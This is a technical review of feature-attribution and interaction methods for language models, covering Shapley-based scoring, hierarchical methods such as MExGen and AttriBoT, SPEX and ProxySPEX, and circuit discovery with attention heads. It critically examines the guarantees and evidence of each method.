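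A user can also ask why the model chose one token instead of another. Yin and Neubig (2022) recommend this in *Interpreting Language Models with Contrastive Explanations*. If a model translates "black" into French as "noir", comparing "noir" with "blanc" should point to "black", whereas comparing it with the feminine "noire" should point to the masculine noun. Yin and Neubig report that such contrasts identified the words behind grammatical choices better than ordinary explanations did, and helped people predict what the model would write.

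Integrated gradients has a further problem with mixture-of-experts models, which send each token to a few of their many sub-networks. The choice of sub-networks can switch abruptly between the baseline and the input, and gradients do not capture the jump. With 200 steps, the scores in Nguyen's experiment missed completeness by a median of 47%, compared with 17% when the choice stayed fixed. The rankings were still useful, since removing the top tokens lowered the score faster than removing random ones for 91% of the tokens explained. The completeness error was only weakly related to success on this test.

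### Scores for answers that vary

Language models usually choose each token at random according to their predicted probabilities, so the same prompt can produce different answers. This affects explanation methods that have the model generate new text, but not those that measure the probability of a fixed answer. In *llmSHAP*, Naudot, Sundqvist and Kampik (2025) examine which properties of the Shapley value still hold when answers vary.

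| Method | Scores sum to the change in output | Interchangeable features score the same | A feature that never changes the output scores 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley value, new answer every time | no | yes | yes |
| Shapley value, stored answers | yes | yes | yes |
| Shapley value within a sliding window | no | no | yes |
| Leave-one-out | no | yes | yes |

Completeness fails in the first row because the Shapley formula adds and subtracts the output for every intermediate set of features, and these outputs may not cancel if the model gives different answers to the same prompt. Storing and reusing each answer makes them cancel. It also reduces the number of model calls for ten features from 10,240 to 1,024.

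The other guarantees are weaker than they appear in the table because they apply only if the measured outputs are equal. Adding an irrelevant sentence rarely leaves the output unchanged, since it creates a different prompt, for which the model randomly generates a separate answer. The sentence's score is then noise, with or without storage. Storage can hide this problem because the scores add up exactly, even though rerunning the whole procedure would give different ones. Averaging several answers per prompt reduces the noise but requires several times as many model calls. With enough repetitions, the average scores satisfy completeness even without storage.

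The sliding window computes Shapley values for a few neighbouring features at a time and keeps all the others in place. Naudot and colleagues use a four-feature example to show that this breaks two guarantees of Shapley values, that the scores add up to the output and that interchangeable features score the same. Their calculation leaves out the features outside the window, although their algorithm keeps them. Including those features gives scores of 1, 1, 0.75 and 0.5, which still break both guarantees. They add up to 3.25 when the output is 2, and the first and third features score differently even though they are interchangeable.

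### From paragraphs down to words

Long documents come with a hierarchy of their own, since paragraphs contain sentences and sentences contain words. Two methods from 2024 use it to avoid scoring every word. MExGen, which Monteiro Paes, Wei and colleagues (2024), in *Multi-Level Explanations for Generative Language Models*, designed for summaries and answers to questions, works as follows:

1. Split the text into sentences and score each one.
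2. Rescale the scores to lie between −1 and 1, and select up to three sentences whose absolute score exceeds a threshold between 0.3 and 0.5. For questions about a short paragraph, select only the top sentence.
3. Split the selected sentences into phrases or words, and keep the other sentences whole.
4. Score this mixed list of units.

A parser supplies phrases of at most ten words. MExGen can use several scoring methods. The most successful, C-LIME, fits a linear model to about ten altered texts per unit and changes at most three units at a time, so the altered texts stay close to the original. For 40 sentences of 20 words each, scoring every word would take about 8,000 runs. Scoring the sentences first takes 400, and splitting three of them into words adds 970.

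Monteiro Paes and colleagues compared MExGen with SHAP's Partition Explainer, which computes Owen values on a tree of tokens. They gave Partition Explainer at least as many runs as MExGen. They then removed the top-scoring text, up to 20% of the tokens, and measured how much the output changed. The table gives the area under the resulting curve, where higher is better.

| Text and model | C-LIME | Leave-one-out | Partition Explainer |
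|---|---|---|---|
| XSUM news, DistilBart | 14.7 | 14.1 | 10.7 |
| XSUM news, Flan-UL2 | 21.3 | 18.4 | 20.0 |
| CNN/Daily Mail news, DistilBart | 13.5 | 13.2 | 9.7 |
| CNN/Daily Mail news, Flan-UL2 | 31.7 | 28.3 | 30.7 |
| SQuAD questions, Flan-T5-Large | 61.2 | 59.9 | 59.4 |

C-LIME outperformed the Partition Explainer in every comparison, but the difference was clear only on DistilBart, the smallest model. The two methods differ in both their units and their scoring method, so these results can't show how much the coarse-to-fine approach contributed.

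In a survey of 88 people who work with language models, participants found C-LIME and the Partition Explainer about equally faithful (p = 0.57). About 56% preferred explanations that went below the sentence level, not significantly more than half. By about two to one, participants preferred scores based on the similarity of the generated texts over scores based on the model's own probabilities. In the automated tests, the probabilities had been the most generally useful choice, so people's impressions were again a poor guide to faithfulness.

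AttriBoT aims only to speed up leave-one-out. In Liu, Kandpal and Raffel (2024), in *AttriBoT*, the score of a sentence s is

log p(answer | question, text) − log p(answer | question, text without s)

AttriBoT first scores whole paragraphs this way and keeps the highest-scoring fraction of them, β. It then joins the remaining paragraphs into a shorter text and scores their sentences by the same formula. If every paragraph has H sentences and the text has C sentences in all, this reduces the computation by a factor of

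H(C − 1) / [ (β²H + 1)C − βH − H ]

For 50 sentences in ten paragraphs, with two paragraphs kept, the factor is about 4.5. As texts get longer and the number of paragraphs kept stays constant, the factor approaches H, so the hierarchy alone can save at most a factor of about the number of sentences in a paragraph.

Most of AttriBoT's speed comes from other shortcuts. Storing the model's intermediate results for text before the removed sentence halves the computation in theory and made scoring 1.6 times faster in practice. Replacing the 70-billion-parameter model with a one-billion-parameter relative cuts computation by a factor of about 70. The small model only has to estimate how likely the large model's answer is. On HotpotQA, its sentence scores correlated at 0.88 with the large model's, and an eight-billion-parameter model's scores correlated at 0.94. Liu and colleagues report that combining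 the shortcuts can make scoring more than 300 times faster than it is without them, and about 30 times faster than writing the answer.

### What a low paragraph score hides

Both methods assume that a paragraph with a low score contains nothing important. As evidence, Liu and colleagues found a correlation of 0.97 on HotpotQA between a paragraph's score and the sum of its sentences' scores. But a sum can be near zero because its parts cancel. Suppose removing one sentence lowers the log probability of the answer by 3, and removing another raises it by 3. These effects sum to 0, so the paragraph scores about 0 and AttriBoT discards both sentences. MExGen's use of absolute values doesn't help, because a sentence whose phrases cancel also has an absolute score near 0. ShapBPT, the image method that splits its highest-scoring regions first, can also miss important parts of a region when their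 effects cancel.

AttriBoT also keeps only the paragraphs with the highest scores, not the highest absolute scores. It would therefore drop a paragraph that counted strongly against the answer, although a user checking a doubtful answer might want to see it.

Repetition causes a different error. If two paragraphs state the same fact, removing either one barely changes the model's output, so both score near 0. Leave-one-out makes this mistake on single sentences too, so comparing AttriBoT with exact leave-one-out scores can't reveal it. If both statements are in the same paragraph, the paragraph scores high and its two sentences score near 0. Showing both levels would let the user see that the sentences can replace each other, but AttriBoT's final list has only the sentences.

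Another of AttriBoT's shortcuts avoids the cancellation problem. It scores every sentence with a small model, then rescores only the highest-scoring ones with the large model. The eight-billion-parameter model found 85% of the sentences with unusually high scores when it kept ten per text. This takes more computation than using the small model alone, and it depends on the two models responding to the text in similar ways.

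### Choosing the unit

Paragraphs and sentences are useful units for dividing articles, but not every prompt. In *Toward Explaining Large Language Models in Software Engineering Tasks*, Vitale, Nguyen-Nguyen and colleagues (2025) argue that programmers don't think about their instructions one token at a time. Their method, FeatureSHAP, divides a request for code into parts such as the task, a rule about capital letters and the definition of a vowel, and divides code into parts such as method signatures and blocks. It then removes combinations of parts and computes Shapley values from how similar the new outputs are to the original output.

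A low score for a requirement is useful to a programmer because it means the model either ignored the requirement or would have met it anyway. The programmer can then read the generated code to find out which. A score for a single token of the requirement would seldom be as useful.

To test FeatureSHAP, Vitale and colleagues added irrelevant parts to the input that left the model's output unchanged. The method gave these parts very low scores, and did better than both random scoring and a language model asked to assign scores. Passing this test is a minimum requirement and shows little about how accurately the method ranks relevant parts. In a survey, 37 professionals found the explanations useful for judging the model's output. FeatureSHAP's scores lie between 0 and 1, so they can't show that one requirement worked against another.

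Vitale and colleagues also describe SyntaxSHAP, which groups words by grammatical links, much as LS-Tree used a parser. They object that grouping by grammar can separate words that express one idea. Their own units have a similar weakness, because a misleading split can hide an interaction inside a unit. If one part of the request reads "ignore case, except in names", a single score for that part can't show that the exception partly reversed the rule.

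### Recovering interactions from masked prompts

*SPEX* (Kang, Butler and colleagues, 2025), short for Spectral Explainer, searches for groups of any size without choosing the groups beforehand. It was designed for inputs of up to about 1,000 features. A thousand features form more than eight trillion groups of five, too many to test one by one. SPEX relies on sparsity, the assumption that only a few groups have much effect.

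It describes the model's output with a Fourier transform for sets:

f(S) = Σ (−1)^|S ∩ T| F(T)

Here S is the set of features left in the prompt, and the sum runs over every group T. The coefficient F(T) is added if an even number of T's members are in S and subtracted if an odd number are. For the invented scores of "not very good", the coefficients are 1.25 for "not", −0.25 for "very", −0.5 for "good", 0.25 for "very good", −0.75 for "not … good" and zero for every other group. The three words do not interact as a group, so multiplying each pair's coefficient by 4 gives its interaction, which is +1 for "very good" and −3 for "not … good".

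SPEX finds the large coefficients in four steps:

1. Run the model on a block of 256 masked prompts. The pattern of masks sorts all the coefficients into 256 bins and reveals only the total in each bin.
2. Repeat the block with some features switched from present to masked or the reverse. A coefficient changes sign if its group contains an odd number of the switched features.
3. If a single large coefficient dominates a bin, use its sign changes to work out which features belong to its group.
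4. Subtract that coefficient from the bins it falls into in other blocks. This may leave another coefficient alone in its bin, so repeat step 3 until nothing new appears.

Switching one feature at a time would take 1,000 repetitions for 1,000 features. SPEX needs only about 50 because it chooses the switches with an error-correcting code, a technique for recovering messages from noisy signals. The total number of runs for n features is about 3 × 256 × 5 × log₂ n, or about 38,000 for 1,000 features. The factor of 5 assumes that few important groups have more than five members.

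Kang and colleagues tested SPEX on film reviews, HotpotQA and DROP, a set of questions that require counting or arithmetic. They used R² to measure how well the recovered coefficients predicted the model's output for 10,000 random masks. R² is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for predictions no better than always giving the average. On long inputs, SPEX did up to about 20% better than methods that score single features.

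Few trees have been put to a test as demanding as this one. But a random mask removes each feature with a probability of one half, so it nearly always leaves between 450 and 550 words of a 1,000-word text. R² therefore measures how well SPEX predicts the model's response to text missing about half its words. SPEX also did better than single-feature scores on long inputs in a separate test that removed only the most influential features from the full input.

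HotpotQA includes human annotations of the sentences needed for each answer. In one text of 128 sentences, SPEX's top group of three consisted of the three annotated sentences. On average, SPEX's ten strongest groups contained a higher share of annotated sentences than those of two other interaction methods. But a group of one annotated sentence scores 100% on this measure, so a high average doesn't show that SPEX found the right combinations. *Not All Interpretation Methods Are Created Equal* (2026) makes the related objection that the annotations are a flat list, while SPEX's groups are logical combinations.

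The groups can suggest causes that single scores miss. Kang and colleagues gave GPT-4o mini a version of the trolley problem in which the trolley is heading away from the five people, so pulling the lever is pointless. The model got the question wrong 92.1% of the time. Using SPEX, they found that both mentions of "trolley", together with "pulling" and "lever", pushed the model toward the wrong answer. They suspect that it had overlearned the original puzzle. A simple test would be to reword the question without those four words.

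### Large groups and their subsets

Butler, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *ProxySPEX*, reduced the number of runs by using another regularity. They found that when a large group has a large coefficient, its subsets usually do too. Using 20 film reviews and 20 captioned images, they removed one member at a time from each group on a list of the strongest groups and counted how often the smaller group was also on the list. The average was above 80% for every length of list.

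The models were DistilBERT, a small text classifier, and CLIP, which matches images with captions. Neither generates text, so the evidence for models that do is indirect. The measure is also lenient, because the empty group counts as a success by definition, and each single feature counts as one if the empty group is on the list. In Butler and colleagues' example, a list of the empty group, two single features and one pair scores 87.5%, although one of the pair's members is not on the list as a single feature.

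A stricter measure, which required every subset of a group to be on the list, gave lower figures for longer lists but still supported the pattern. The result is not circular, because the coefficients came from SPEX, which doesn't assume the pattern.

However, part of this pattern comes from the mathematics of the Fourier transform. Suppose a model outputs 1 if three words are all present and 0 otherwise. Under the definition of interaction used for "not very good", only the group of three interacts. In the Fourier transform, all eight subsets of the three words have coefficients of size ⅛, so the pattern would be perfect even though no pair has any effect. The pattern makes the search easier, but it is weak evidence that models build large combinations out of smaller ones.

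To use the pattern, ProxySPEX runs the language model on randomly masked prompts, trains gradient-boosted decision trees to predict the outputs, and calculates the trees' Fourier coefficients exactly. At a branch on whether "good" is present, each existing group gets the average of its coefficients from the two sides, and the same group with "good" added gets half the difference. A branch on "not" followed by one on "good" can therefore produce coefficients for "not", "good" and the pair. About 200 coefficients were enough to keep nearly all of the accuracy.

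These decision trees are only a means of calculation, and the user sees a list of groups.

The experiments used between 2n log₂ n and 8n log₂ n masked prompts for n features, or about 1,300 to 5,300 for 100 features. Butler and colleagues estimated that SPEX needs about 20,000 for the same number of features. On the film reviews and captioned images, ProxySPEX matched SPEX's accuracy with about a tenth of the runs, but it was only about three times as fast for DistilBERT and five times as fast for CLIP.

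Across four datasets, ProxySPEX predicted the outputs for new masks about 15% to 25% better than the lasso, a linear regression that sets small scores to zero. The lasso stopped improving as the number of masks grew, which suggests that the part of the output it couldn't predict depended on interactions. With the same number of masks, SPEX often did worse than the lasso.

ProxySPEX fails when groups of features have coefficients but their subsets don't. Butler and colleagues built an artificial function of this kind from ten random groups of five features, and the decision trees predicted it poorly. A user can detect such a failure by checking the trees' predictions on masks that weren't used to train them. Both the SPEX and ProxySPEX papers acknowledge that people find interactions harder to interpret than single scores, and neither method solves this problem.

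### Attention heads as features

The same methods work on parts of the model instead of parts of the prompt. Each layer of a transformer contains several attention heads, which separately determine how much each token's representation draws on the others. Butler and colleagues treated the heads of Llama-3.1-8B as features. They took three layers (96 heads) at a time and switched off 5,000 random combinations of heads while the model answered 120 multiple-choice questions on American history.

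ProxySPEX then predicted which heads could be removed with the least loss of accuracy. On the remaining 111 questions, the models pruned this way were more accurate than those pruned using the lasso or the best of 5,000 random combinations. Each question accounts for 0.9 percentage points of accuracy, so small differences between the methods would mean little. Interactions mattered more in the later layers, especially between heads in the same layer.

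A circuit is a set of model parts responsible for a behaviour. The usual way to find one, activation patching, replaces a part's activity with its activity on a different prompt and measures the effect on the output. This is slow because it tests the parts one by one. In *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, Syed, Rager and Conmy use gradients to estimate all the effects at once, with two forward passes and one backward pass. Like any plain gradient, the estimate can be misleadingly small where the output has levelled off.

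A third approach uses contextual decomposition, which Hsu, Zhou and colleagues (2025) extended to transformers as CD-T in *Efficient Automated Circuit Discovery in Transformers using Contextual Decomposition*. In the 2018 method, β was the part of each internal value that came from a chosen phrase. CD-T can instead use β for the part that comes from a chosen attention head, and it follows that part through the later layers. It therefore needs neither gradients nor a separate replacement experiment for each head. It can also work with parts of the model larger than a single head.

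The doubts about the split still apply. In the earlier examples, a phrase could get a positive score from a unit whose output was zero. If a head gets credit in the same way, the circuit may include heads that the model doesn't need. Switching off everything outside the circuit shows whether the circuit is sufficient, but finding unnecessary heads requires switching off heads inside it as well. A circuit also doesn't show whether the model forms "very good" before applying "not", because a head can take part in both steps.

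Most circuit research uses matched pairs of artificial sentences that differ, for example, in one name. *Beyond Transfer Accuracy* (2026) adapts CD-T to ordinary text by comparing activity with an average over examples from each class. The method then retrains only the selected heads and some normalisation layers to recognise sentiment in languages with little training data. The results were competitive with other ways of adapting the model. They would be evidence for the circuit itself only if retraining the same number of random heads worked less well.

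### Lists instead of trees

None of these newer methods produces the kind of tree that ACD and HEDGE do.

| Method | Features | Source of the groups | What the user gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partition Explainer | tokens | tree fixed in advance | tree of additive scores |
| MExGen | sentences, phrases, words | document and parser | one list with mixed levels |
| AttriBoT | paragraphs, then sentences | document | list of sentences |
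| FeatureSHAP | parts of a request or program | division by meaning | list of separate parts |
| SPEX and ProxySPEX | words, sentences, image patches, heads | the model's outputs | list of groups that can overlap |
| CD-T | attention heads or larger parts | the model's internal values | circuit |

MExGen and AttriBoT use a hierarchy to select which parts of the text to examine more closely, and could display the scores from both levels with little extra computation. This would show a reversal between a sentence and its paragraph, but not how the words of a phrase combine. Monteiro Paes and colleagues suggest adding hierarchical explanations to MExGen in future work.

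SPEX and ProxySPEX lose less by giving up the tree, because their overlapping groups can include both "very good" and "not … good". Their coefficients could also be used to build a tree. The formula for f(S) predicts the output for any set of features, so a grouping method such as HEDGE could use these predictions instead of calling the language model again. But the predictions would be least reliable for the small groups at the bottom of the tree. Scoring "very good" alone in a 500-word review requires predicting the output with the other 498 words masked, and the random masks used for training almost never remove that many.
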